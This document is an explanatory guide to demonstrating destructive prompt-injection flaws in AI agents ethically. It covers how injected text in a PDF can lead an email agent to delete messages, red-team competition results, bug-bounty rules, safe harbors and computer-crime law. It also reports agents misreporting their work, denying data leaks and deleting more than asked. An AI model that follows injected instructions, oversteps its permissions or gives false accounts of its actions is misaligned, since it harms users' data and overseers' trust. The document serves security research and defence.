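# Proving the impact of AI-feature vulnerabilities with destructive actions: methods, safe practice and ethics

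## How an AI feature can be made to change or delete data

Many software products now contain an AI feature, in which a language model reads content and can answer or act for a user. For example, an email program may offer to summarize the inbox, and a code editor may offer to fix a bug. A feature that can act can also act wrongly, and it has a security flaw if an unauthorized person can choose the wrong action. Researchers who find such a flaw have to show the product's owner how serious it is, either by making data leak or by a destructive action, meaning a step that deletes, overwrites or disables data or a resource. Deleting data can demonstrate the flaw without exposing anyone's secrets, but whoever runs the test is responsible for what is deleted.

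### From a request to a deletion

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online PDF with hidden instructions that lead an email assistant, through quite ordinary steps, to delete the user's messages.

The user asks for a summary of the PDF. The product's software sends this request to the model with descriptions of the available tools, such as one that opens a file, one that lists messages and one that deletes a message. The model can't run these tools itself. It can only output text, which may include a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments and that the software carries out. The model calls the tool that opens the PDF, and the software adds the file's contents to the model's input. The PDF contains an instruction to delete messages. If the model follows it, it calls the deletion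 tool before writing the summary the user asked for. The software runs this call as it ran the first, with the user's login and permissions, so the mail server receives a valid request from an account that is allowed to make it.

A model that works through several steps and tool calls like this is called an agent. Text that makes it follow an attacker's instructions is called a prompt injection. The attacker in the example didn't need the user's password, and no program crashed or misread its input.

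The model takes in the developer's rules, the user's request and the PDF as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it operates on. Markers show where each part begins, but they are also tokens. Developers train models to rank instructions by their source, so that they obey the user and treat the PDF only as material to work with. Models learn a tendency to respect the markers, which is stronger in some models than in others, but the surrounding software does not enforce it.

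Better training would not fully solve the problem, because the same words can be data or a command. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a sentence that asks the reader to send the completed report to an address. That sentence is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A filter that inspects only the document cannot distinguish the two cases. Timing adds to the difficulty, because an injection may take effect only under some condition, or may be stored in the agent's long-term memory and act in a later session, when the document is no longer open.

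Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, calls preventing prompt injection impossible in the general case. That may be too strong. A reader commented on the post that the supporting paper concerned a different problem, and that another architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The reader granted that models which take in a single undifferentiated stream may always be open to some confusion.

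### Who writes the injected text

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions themselves. Users are usually allowed to delete their own files, so someone who persuades an assistant to delete them has not found a vulnerability. Direct injection matters when the AI feature has permissions that the user lacks. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes such a case, in which a feature meant to read one user's documents connects to the document store through a privileged account that can access every user's documents.

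In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the injected text into content that the model will read on someone else's behalf, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code repository. The victim does nothing unusual. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this attack "agent hijacking".

Current models resist direct attacks better than indirect ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The figures come from different tests, so their ratio means little, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be a measurement artifact.

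### What a deletion harms

Security engineers judge harm to data by three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data. Integrity means that the data are correct and complete, and that nobody has changed them without authorization. Availability means that the people who need the data can access them.

Exfiltration breaks confidentiality by moving data to a place where someone without a right to it can read it. It typically leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing. Deletion doesn't reveal a file's contents, but it stops the owner from opening the file and leaves the collection it belonged to incomplete. A ledger that has lost an entry, for example, gives a wrong total. Overwriting mainly damages integrity, because the record still exists but now contains false information.

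MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains ATLAS, a catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems, which has a separate entry for each kind of harm. *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0101) covers an adversary who destroys data by invoking an agent's tool "capable of performing mutative operations", meaning operations that change something. The definition mentions only availability, but destroying data also damages its integrity. *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0086) also involves tools that can write. In this case, the agent puts sensitive information in the arguments of a tool call that writes an email or document the adversary can read. An adversary may therefore be able to use the same write permission to steal data or destroy it, depending on what the tool writes and where.

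An agent can also destroy data through a series of steps that each look harmless. Kurakin and colleagues cite an example from earlier work in which an agent lists the files in a directory, encrypts them and deletes the originals. Together, these steps amount to a ransomware attack.

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger was already cataloging prompt injections against commercial products, including one that extracted personal information from Microsoft Copilot and another that planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. Newer models have long since replaced the ones involved, so these cases are no longer evidence about current risk.

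### Excessive agency

An injection determines what the model tries to do, but its ability to do it depends on the powers the developer has given it. OWASP calls it excessive agency when those powers exceed what the task needs. The model may have too much functionality, as when a developer needs a tool that reads documents and picks one that can also modify and delete them. It may have too many permissions, as when a tool meant only to read data logs in to the database with an account that can also update and delete records. It may also have too much autonomy, as when deletion is a legitimate part of the job but the product deletes data without asking the user to confirm.

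OWASP counts this as a vulnerability whatever triggers it. An ambiguous request or a model error can cause the same deletion as an attack. A report on a destructive flaw therefore normally has two faults to describe, the route by which outside text reached the model and the power the model should not have had. The owner can often fix the second more reliably than the first. OWASP advises removing unneeded functions, giving the tool the narrowest permissions that will do, requiring human approval for high-impact actions, and having the downstream system rather than the model decide what is allowed.

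Prompt injection remains first in the 2026 edition of OWASP's top 10 security risks for LLM applications, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (SC Media, *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*). Injection keeps its rank despite a fairly low number of recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The case for excessive agency may be stronger. In OWASP's September announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly, though Zenity sells security for agents and so has a commercial interest in the claim. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, advises developers to assume that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable controls around what it can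 reach.

### How often the attack works

The largest body of evidence on indirect injection comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and US and UK government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for a $40,000 prize pool by attacking 13 models, most of them from 2025. The organizers built 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools in fields such as finance and health care, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a screen by mouse and keyboard. In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of outside content and tried to make the agent take one specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the agent's final reply from giving the user any hint of that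 action.

About 3% of the attempts succeeded (8,648 of 271,588), including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded most often against tool-calling agents (4.82%), followed by screen-operating agents (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%).

These rates overstate the danger in some respects. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew the exact tool call they had to produce, which a real attacker seldom does, and the organizers had asked vendors to switch off their additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. For deletion, however, the headline rate is too low in one respect, because it counts only attacks that the agent's reply concealed, and the user loses the files whether or not the agent mentions it.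 Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, and only about half of these also met the concealment requirement.

Models have improved since then. Figures quoted by Schneier in July 2026 put the chance of breaking Claude Opus 5 at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the chances are 3.1% and 20.0%. If attempts were independent, 3.1% would grow to about 38% after fifteen, well above 20.0%, so successes seem to be concentrated in certain scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Progress is uneven, though. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, 19.6% of attack runs succeeded on average, and attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5 (26.3%) than on the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%).

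Low success rates for known attacks also don't show that a model will resist new ones. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks carried over from the competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then had a team of AI agents search for new injections, with up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. The agents succeeded in 34 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, and in at least 90 against each of the others. Each attack aimed to trigger an arbitrary tool call unrelated to the user's task, usually a harmless one, and the Gemini models ran without their outer defenses. A model might well refuse to delete data even if it would add a stray entry to a health log. The experiment therefore shows that attackers can still redirect current models, but not how often they could make a given product delete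 something.

### Bug bounties and the burden of proof

That last question usually reaches a company through its bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in specified products under set rules. Reports first go through triage, in which the company's security staff or a bounty platform acting for the company decides whether the flaw is real and how severe it is. These reviewers see many reports and cannot take a claim of damage on trust.

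An agent's statement that it has deleted a file, or would do so if asked, is generated text and can be false. Reports about AI features often make the mistake of offering such statements as evidence. The competition accounted for this by having a program check the agent's tool calls or screen actions against the target in nearly all scenarios, separately from any judgment of the reply. In a typical winning attack, the reply gave no sign of what the agent had done.

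Even a genuine tool call doesn't prove that data changed. Many tools in the competition returned simulated or prepared results, so an attack could count as successful when the agent requested the harmful action but no real record changed. In a live product, the server may reject the call because the account lacks permission, or a confirmation window may stop it. A triager who wants to know whether outside text can destroy a user's data therefore needs to see the state of that data before and after the attack, from a source other than the conversation with the model.

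## Checking what the program and the law permit

To get that evidence, a researcher has to make a live product delete something. Even if the researcher means well, the company that runs the product has to permit the test, and whoever owns the data has to agree to lose it. If the AI feature can reach other companies' services, their terms apply too. Most large software companies publish rules of engagement, which state the tests they permit on their systems. Many also offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research within stated conditions.

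It is fastest to check first whether the asset is in scope, then whether the program permits the action, then whose data the action could touch, and finally whose terms govern the connected services. Before testing, the researcher should ask the program about anything still unclear.

### Scope

A program's scope is the list of products and systems that outsiders may test. A product's brand name doesn't reliably show whose scope it falls under. Microsoft owns GitHub, but excludes GitHub, LinkedIn and Activision Blizzard from its *Security Testing Rules of Engagement* and refers researchers to those companies. GitHub accepts reports about the coding agent and command-line tool of its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, but sends researchers to Microsoft for the chat extension and inline suggestions in the Visual Studio Code editor. The right company to receive a report about an injected comment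 in a code repository may therefore depend on where the developer was using Copilot.

A researcher may have permission to test a product and still earn nothing for a valid finding. Microsoft's rules of engagement cover every online product the company owns or manages, including its AI services, but its *Copilot Bounty Program* pays only for flaws in the consumer Copilot on listed websites and apps, in the Edge browser, in Windows, and on WhatsApp and Telegram.

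Permission also depends on who operates the servers. In the February 2025 version of its general rules, Google excluded Google-branded sites that vendors or partners may operate, applications that customers host on Google Cloud, and companies it had acquired within the previous six months. Cloud customers can authorize tests of their own applications, but Google does not do so for them.

Scope changes often. Google (2023) published a table of AI attack scenarios that excluded, for example, using a model to do harm that other tools already made possible. Google has since opened a separate program for AI products, and Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists attacks that modify a victim's account or data as in scope. Microsoft revised its Copilot page in April and October 2026 and last updated the terms in its *Bounty Program Guidelines* on November 20, 2026.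 Anyone who takes part after a change agrees to the new terms. A researcher should read the rules on the day of the test and keep a dated copy.

### Permission to delete a file

The companies mostly write general rules about accounts and data, so a researcher has to interpret whether those rules allow making an AI feature delete a file. Microsoft's and Google's rules are on the pages already named, and GitHub's are in its *Rules of Engagement*. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for AI-specific harms that may not count as ordinary security flaws. According to SecurityWeek, it follows the rules of OpenAI's existing security bounty with several additions. Both programs run on Bugcrowd, and a researcher needs to read both sets of rules there.

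On a plain reading, all four companies' rules let researchers delete a decoy file (one with invented contents that nobody needs) in their own account. The companies differ more in what they accept as a finding.

| Program | Own decoy file | Someone else's file | What the deletion has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, in the researcher's own tenant and within the initial proof of concept | Only with the owner's explicit written consent | For consumer Copilot, an effect on a user other than the attacker |
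| GitHub | Yes, in accounts and repositories the researcher owns | No | For Copilot, a bypassed confirmation, permission or review |
| OpenAI | Yes, in test accounts the researcher owns | No | Attacker text reliably causing a harmful action by the victim's agent |
| Google | Yes, in the researcher's own accounts | No | A valid attack scenario with a demonstrated effect |

Microsoft's rules prohibit "damage of data or property without explicit written consent from the owner". Researchers can give that consent for files they create themselves. Microsoft also encourages researchers to create test accounts or trial tenants (a tenant is one organization's separate area of a cloud service). It encourages them to try to break out of the boundaries of its AI systems too, as long as they stay within their own tenant or have explicit authorization.

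Microsoft's rules are less clear about how far such a test may go. One sentence prohibits using a flaw "beyond initial proof of concept", while another on the same page prohibits any action "beyond initial identification and reporting". A researcher can delete one decoy file as the proof of concept under the first wording. The second is stricter: a researcher who has seen injected text cause a harmless edit has already identified the flaw, and would need Microsoft's agreement before testing a deletion.

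Microsoft's Copilot program doesn't normally pay for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker. The researcher therefore needs an attacker account and a victim account, and must own both. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that OpenAI explicitly requires any victim account to be a test account belonging to the researcher, and that the test must not put any real account at risk. OpenAI lists harmful actions by a hijacked agent alongside leaks of sensitive information, so a deletion can qualify even if no data leaks. The attack must also meet a reproduction threshold.

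At GitHub, getting the report accepted is the harder part. Suppose an injected comment makes the coding agent delete a file in the repository it is working on and submit the deletion as a pull request, a proposed change that a person reviews before it takes effect. GitHub regards this as the intended design because the reviewer can reject the change. The deletion becomes a valid finding if it reaches a protected branch without the required review, or if the agent reaches a repository outside its assignment. If the user approved the change, GitHub attributes the result to the user's decision.

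Google asks researchers to report a flaw as soon as they discover it, and promises to consider the maximum impact even if the reporter couldn't fully analyze it. But it judges a report's quality by the impact shown rather than by potential impact. Deleting one decoy file, with a short explanation of how an attacker would reach a real one, should satisfy both rules.

Anthropic's policy is worded more strictly. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic expects researchers to take only actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a flaw exists, and to avoid harmful ones such as exfiltrating or deleting data. Because Anthropic names deletion, a researcher should ask before deleting even an invented file in their own account, although doing so arguably harms nobody.

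### Data owners and connected services

A researcher who owns an account may not own everything the account can reach. A test account in an employer's tenant may have access to shared folders, and a colleague may now depend on a file the researcher created. Deleting a calendar event can remove it from other people's calendars. GitHub therefore prohibits tests in repositories or organizations that the researcher doesn't own, even if the researcher has permission to edit them. Using a new tenant with no other users avoids most of these problems.

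Connected services are harder to isolate. Many agents connect to outside tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). One company's assistant can then delete a file that another company stores. The assistant's developer can permit an attack on the assistant, but can't permit one on the other company's servers. OpenAI therefore requires MCP tests to comply with the terms of service of any third party involved.

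Microsoft also says that it cannot authorize research in another company's name, and it does not promise to defend or compensate a researcher if that company objects. GitHub uses almost identical language. For example, Microsoft includes Copilot on WhatsApp in its bounty program, but Meta owns WhatsApp. Microsoft's permission covers Copilot's behavior, and a test that interferes with WhatsApp itself would need Meta's permission.

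It is often simplest to leave the third party out. A researcher can connect the agent to a small file server on their own computer and fill the server with decoy files. The test then shows that injected text can trigger a deletion through a connected tool, but not that a particular commercial service would have accepted the request. If the claim depends on that service, the service's rules have to permit the test.

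GitHub's own MCP server acts with the user's credentials, and GitHub treats the server's tool descriptions as advice to the AI program that calls the tools. By that standard, an injection that makes the program choose the wrong tool is not a flaw in the server. To prove a flaw in the server, the researcher has to show it returning data or performing an action that the user's access token should not allow.

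A report may still turn out to affect another company. Microsoft and GitHub promise to pass on only non-identifying content, after notifying the researcher and obtaining the third party's written commitment not to take legal action. They share the researcher's name only with the researcher's written permission. If the third party sues anyway, Microsoft and GitHub will make it known that the researcher followed the program's rules, which may help in court but does not cover legal fees.

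### Asking when the rules are silent

Microsoft and GitHub ask researchers to contact them before doing anything their policies don't address. Both treat such contact as a significant factor when deciding whether someone who broke a rule acted in good faith. Microsoft also tells researchers to stop and get in touch if they are unsure whether an action is safe.

A useful question to the program is specific enough to answer with yes or no. In it, the researcher names the product and feature, states that they own both the attacker's and the victim's accounts, and describes the planned deletion, including the number of files and whether the product keeps a recoverable copy. They list every connected service and its operator. They should also ask whether the program would accept a less destructive proof, since the answer may make the deletion unnecessary.

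If the researcher has already found the flaw, the question belongs in the report itself. Microsoft requires researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they identify it, and limits discussion of case details to its reporting portal until public disclosure. A general inquiry on a community channel could reveal the flaw to others. The company may also prefer to carry out the destructive step itself, on a system where engineers can restore the data. GitHub takes this approach to denial-of-service flaws, which make a service unavailable. Researchers must stop testing as soon as they think they have affected availability, and GitHub's security team works out the full impact.

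A program's failure to reply does not count as permission. Until it answers, the researcher can submit the evidence they have so far and explain which test they held back and why.

### Safe harbors

Rules of engagement set out what a researcher may do, and a safe harbor states what the company will do in return. HackerOne, which hosts bug bounties for other organizations, offers them two standard safe harbor texts. Its Gold Standard Safe Harbor, introduced in 2022, covers research on conventional systems such as websites and software. HackerOne defines good-faith research as work done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security or safety.

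HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20. It extends protection to tests of a model's behavior, such as attempts to bypass its safety training or produce unintended outputs, which may not count as traditional security research. Organizations that adopt it agree to treat such research as authorized, not to take legal action, and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized research.

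The older text probably covers a deletion through prompt injection, because an unauthorized change to data is an ordinary security problem. The newer text is still useful because it makes it harder for an organization to argue that persuading a model to misbehave is a breach of its usage policy rather than research.

Neither text authorizes testing an out-of-scope product. HackerOne states that adoption does not change a program's scope. The AI version covers only systems that the adopting organization owns or controls, and it can't bind the operator of a connected service. HackerOne enables the older safe harbor by default for new programs, but the program's owner has to select the AI version. A researcher should therefore look for both on the program's page.

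The texts also differ from some companies' own safe harbors on who decides whether research was in good faith. HackerOne says an organization should not decide this alone or withdraw protection retroactively, but Microsoft and GitHub reserve the sole right to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith. That right puts a researcher at greater risk in deletion tests than in most others, because a company whose customers have lost data may be less inclined to believe the researcher.

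The idea of a safe harbor specifically for AI research dates from 2024. According to Stanford HAI's summary, the proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none gave researchers comprehensive protection. Companies often blocked safety research through their terms of service or suspended the accounts of researchers who reported flaws. That March, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Researchers still risk losing their accounts even where legal action is unlikely. Google, for example, recommends using a separate account for testing only, because it does not guarantee that it will restore an account it disables.

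### Reading and deleting in law

A company's promise matters because computer-crime laws can apply to research as well as to theft or sabotage. The law of the country where the researcher works, where the servers are or where the victim lives may apply. In each of the legal systems below, deleting data can trigger an offense that reading it does not.

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). One offense is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information. Separate offenses cover damage, which the statute defines as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data". Copying a file impairs neither, but deleting it makes the data unavailable and so counts as damage.

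The most serious damage offense is knowingly sending a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorization. It doesn't require unauthorized access. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who had deleted his employer's files using access that came with his job. In prompt injection, the agent acts with the victim's valid login, so a defense lawyer could dispute whether the person who wrote the injected text "accessed" the victim's account at all. That argument would not be a defense to the damage charge if the text was meant to cause a deletion and did.

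Lack of intent is not always a defense either. Someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization commits a lesser offense if the access causes damage and loss, even unintentionally. A researcher working outside a program's scope could therefore be liable if an agent deletes more than the injected text requested.

Deletion also makes the financial harm easier to prove. The CFAA counts the cost of investigating an incident and restoring data as loss, and a company can usually sue once its losses reach $5,000 within a year. Losses on that scale can raise the maximum sentence for intentional damage to ten years, compared with one year for the basic offense of obtaining information.

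Microsoft and GitHub both declare that research consistent with their policies is "authorized" conduct under the CFAA. Researchers who delete their own decoy files under those policies have the operator's permission for the test and, as the files' owners, have agreed to the loss. If the agent deletes a stranger's file, that person has not consented, and the company's policy does not prevent them from suing.

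Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy against charging people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not bind state prosecutors or private companies that sue. It also requires researchers to design their work to avoid harm, which would be hard to claim after deliberately deleting someone else's data. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's language does not necessarily apply to all AI research. Studies of a model's general behavior are probably less well covered than research on a flaw that lets outsiders change data.

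The UK has no comparable policy in statute. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which was written to secure computer material "against unauthorised access or modification", also has separate offenses. Unauthorized access carries up to two years in prison. An unauthorized act normally carries up to ten years if the person intends to impair data or block access to it, or is reckless about doing so.

The British government plans to add a legal defense for researchers, but the version that emerged in May 2026 would not cover a deletion test. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people briefed on the plans, that the defense would apply only to scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, so they could not confirm that it was real or assess its severity. Only British nationals with a particular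 accreditation, which about 300 people hold, would qualify. The government again promises a defense in its National Cyber Action Plan, launched on December 9. KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* reports that the plan does not specify who would qualify and that the government has not yet published the bill. For now, researchers in the UK depend on permission from the program and the data's owner.

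A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalize illegal access and, separately, illegal interference with data, which includes deleting it. Both offenses cover intentional acts "without right", at least in cases that are not minor. Each country implements the directive through its own law, with its own exceptions for research. The Record reports that UK industry representatives regard Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium as less restrictive than Britain. Since 2023 Belgium has protected researchers who look for flaws without the owner's prior permission if they meet certain conditions, including doing no more than is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw. A researcher would struggle to justify a deletion under that condition if a harmless edit could have verified the same flaw.

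## Choosing the least harmful proof that settles the question

Deleting a decoy file may not be the right test, even when the researcher has permission to do it. A report of a destructive flaw contains several claims: that outside text changed what the model did, that the software carried out the resulting tool call, that such a call can destroy data, and that the data can belong to someone other than the attacker. A triager may doubt only one of these, so the researcher should work out which one and choose the least harmful test that would give a different result if that claim were false.

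### Seven proofs in order of risk

In every row of the table except the last, the researcher owns all the accounts and data involved.

| Proof | What it proves | What it leaves open | Can the researcher undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a tool call that never runs | Injected text made the model request the action | Whether the product would have carried it out | There is nothing to undo |
| Creating a harmless marker, such as an empty note with a random name | The software runs a call that the user didn't ask for | Whether the agent can change or delete existing data | Yes, by removing the marker |
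| Editing a decoy record | The agent can overwrite existing data | Whether it can also delete | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Moving a decoy to the trash | The deletion tool works, and no permission check or confirmation stops it | Whether an attacker could destroy the data for good | Yes, until the product empties the trash |
| Permanently deleting a decoy | The user can't get the data back | Whether the operator has a backup, and whether other users' data is within reach | No, but the researcher can make a new decoy |
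| Reading one's own planted secret | Protected data can reach the attacker | Whether the agent can change or delete anything | No, because copies may remain in logs |
| Reading other people's data | The flaw exposes real users | Whether the agent can change or delete anything | No |

The researcher can record a call without running it by connecting the agent to a stand-in tool that only logs requests. If the product asks for confirmation before a call, the researcher can decline. *Web LLM attacks*, a training page from the web security software company PortSwigger, recommends that users see a confirmation step before a model calls an external service. In a product with this step, the recorded call may be all there is to prove, since the attacker still needs the user to agree. Without it, the researcher can't stop the call in the live product and has to choose one that does no harm.

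A marker is the obvious choice. *RCE SQL and file upload restrictions*, a testing policy of Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency, describes the same idea for flaws that let an outsider run commands on a server. The tester puts a file in a temporary folder, reads it, and removes it right after confirming the flaw. But many systems grant the rights to create, edit and delete separately, so a marker is weak evidence that an attacker could delete data. An edit is stronger evidence, because someone who can overwrite every field of a record can destroy its contents without calling a deletion tool. A triager who accepts the edit may need nothing further.

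Some agents have a deletion tool that can only move items to the trash. An attacker can't use it to do more than that, so a researcher proves nothing about the flaw by then emptying the trash by hand. Permanent deletion is necessary only if the report claims that the agent can bypass or empty the trash, or that the product doesn't have one.

Reading one's own planted secret can be riskier than permanently deleting a decoy, because a read can return more than its target and nobody can recall a copy. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tried over two weeks to break agents that had their own email accounts. One researcher asked an agent for a list of recent messages and received 124 records, most of them unrelated to that researcher. A further request returned the full text of nine unrelated emails. This risk nearly disappears in a new account that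 contains only the planted secret, and the read may then be safer than the deletion.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

Changing a decoy file exposes no personal information, whereas extracting data can. Anyone with access to the account can also confirm the change by checking whether the file is in the folder, without relying on the model. Text that a model prints is harder to verify because the model may have invented it (hallucination), and invented text can look the same as retrieved text.

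Agents often misreport their work even when nobody is attacking them. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents against records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated the agent's success. One agent said it had repaired a database with missing tables, but its new code discarded every command it was supposed to run, and the user got the same errors as before.

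*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required them to read a set of files. The agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. These rates are high enough that a triager can reasonably ignore an agent's own report of what it did, although they don't measure how often a hijacked agent misreports a deletion.

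A real change can also contain invented content. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed progress on a travel booking without any tool output to support the claim, then created real calendar events from the reservation details. The events would prove that the agent could write to the calendar, but not that it had seen a reservation. A researcher who uses a marker should therefore specify its exact text in advance and compare the result with it.

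The outside check also has to examine the right system. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which a researcher asked an agent owned by someone else to delete an email containing a fictional password. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it reset its local mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then opened the mailbox on the mail provider's website and found the message still there. The local mail program had lost access to the account, so only a check on the provider's server could reveal the mistake.

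A model's denial is not reliable evidence either. *When AI Trust Breaks* describes a demonstration by the security company Check Point in which ChatGPT told a user it had sent no data to any outside party while the researchers' server was receiving a patient's identity and medical assessment.

A well-chosen secret solves most of these problems with using extraction as a proof. A researcher can plant a string of twelve characters, each drawn at random from 26 letters and ten digits, which allows 36¹², or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸, possible strings. If the planted string turns up in the attacker's account, and never appeared in that account's prompts, files or stored memory, the model didn't guess it. Shapira and colleagues used a simpler version. They invented a mailbox owner with a bank account and a Social Security number and placed these details in ordinary emails. The agent refused a direct request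 for the Social Security number but forwarded the whole email containing it, and the researchers could compare the result with what they had planted.

A state change is a much better test than reading unknown data, but only slightly better than reading a planted string. The state change and the planted string are both safe, so the choice between them should depend on the harm the researcher alleges. A researcher who claims that outside text can delete files doesn't need to show that it can also steal them.

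### The ChatGPT report on Bugcrowd

Someone who receives unknown data by accident has no planted string to compare it with. *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026), published with a report disclosed on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, describes such a case. Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, says that during ordinary use, ChatGPT gave him detailed information that came from neither his account nor his uploads, including someone's health data. One of his reports has "prompt injection" in its title, but he says no injected text was involved.

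A reviewer closed the first report as "Not reproducible" and asked for more information and proof of impact. The platform treated a second report as a duplicate. After Uzonyi filed a third, marked urgent, Bugcrowd and OpenAI reopened the earlier case. They told him that a broader internal review had validated the underlying technical issue, which occurred "only in narrow conditions". The report received a P1 rating, used for critical flaws, and a $2,000 reward. OpenAI fixed the issue.

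Uzonyi's document contradicts itself about what OpenAI confirmed. The abstract says the company confirmed that the output was authentic session and file data belonging to another user, including protected health information. But the chronology says OpenAI did not confirm that the content was authentic, belonged to another user, or contained personal or health information. OpenAI acknowledged only that Uzonyi had seen unexpected output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information" unrelated to his conversation.

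The narrower account is more reliable because it sets out OpenAI's position in detail and goes against the author's interest. The rating and the reward suggest that OpenAI considered the fault serious, but they don't establish whether the data belonged to anyone, or to whom. Uzonyi offers two possible causes, a mix-up in a cache shared between users and a document search that failed to filter by user, but he tested neither and had no access to OpenAI's systems.

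He calls this difficulty the "Hallucination Triaging Dilemma". An outsider may not be able to tell a real leak from convincing text the model made up, even by repeating the prompt. He proposes that no company should close a report of leaked personal data as unreproducible until a reviewer with access to the server logs has compared the output with real records. That seems right, since a rare fault may never recur on demand. He also wants reviewers to treat specific, consistent details as a reason to make this comparison. That is fair, but such details are weak evidence that a leak is real, because models often invent them.

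A similar case involving Google remains unresolved. The bot-detection company hCaptcha deliberately triggered an error in Google's Gemini API and got back what looked like another user's coding notebook. hCaptcha's *Verifying Security Issues in Generative AI APIs* (2026) explains that the researchers had sent nothing about coding, so the model was less likely to have invented the notebook. They also searched the web for identical passages, in case the model was repeating its training data, and found none.

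They then looked for contradictions in the notebook and found many. The notebook loaded a component from a module that doesn't exist. It also displayed the dimensions of a table with 40,000 rows and 146,144 columns, which would take up about 47 gigabytes, but reported running out of memory only at a later step. These contradictions suggest the notebook was invented, but someone who edited a real notebook after running it could have left similar errors. Google couldn't reproduce the behavior and concluded that it might be a hallucination, which hCaptcha accepts as possible. hCaptcha still published the notebook, which exposed another user's work a second time if the leak was real.

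A planted string might not have helped in either case. It works when the researcher can direct the leak toward a second account they control. If a fault returns data from an arbitrary user of a service as large as ChatGPT, the researcher's own string will almost never appear. The researcher should then stop, keep only what the company needs to find the event, and ask the company to search its records. hCaptcha points out that an operator that stores prompts, or hashes of them (short fingerprints computed from the text), could easily check whether anyone had sent a given long passage.

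A deletion test seldom runs into this difficulty, because the researcher decides beforehand what should disappear.

### The case against deleting a decoy

Still, there are good reasons to avoid deletion. Agents sometimes delete more than they were told to, and the owner of a wrongly deleted file may lose it for good, whereas a file read by mistake is still there. But a leak can be worse in the long run, because a disclosed medical record can't be made private again, while deleted data may be restored from a backup. The comparison is closer than advocates of either method tend to admit, and it depends on whether the account contains anything besides decoys.

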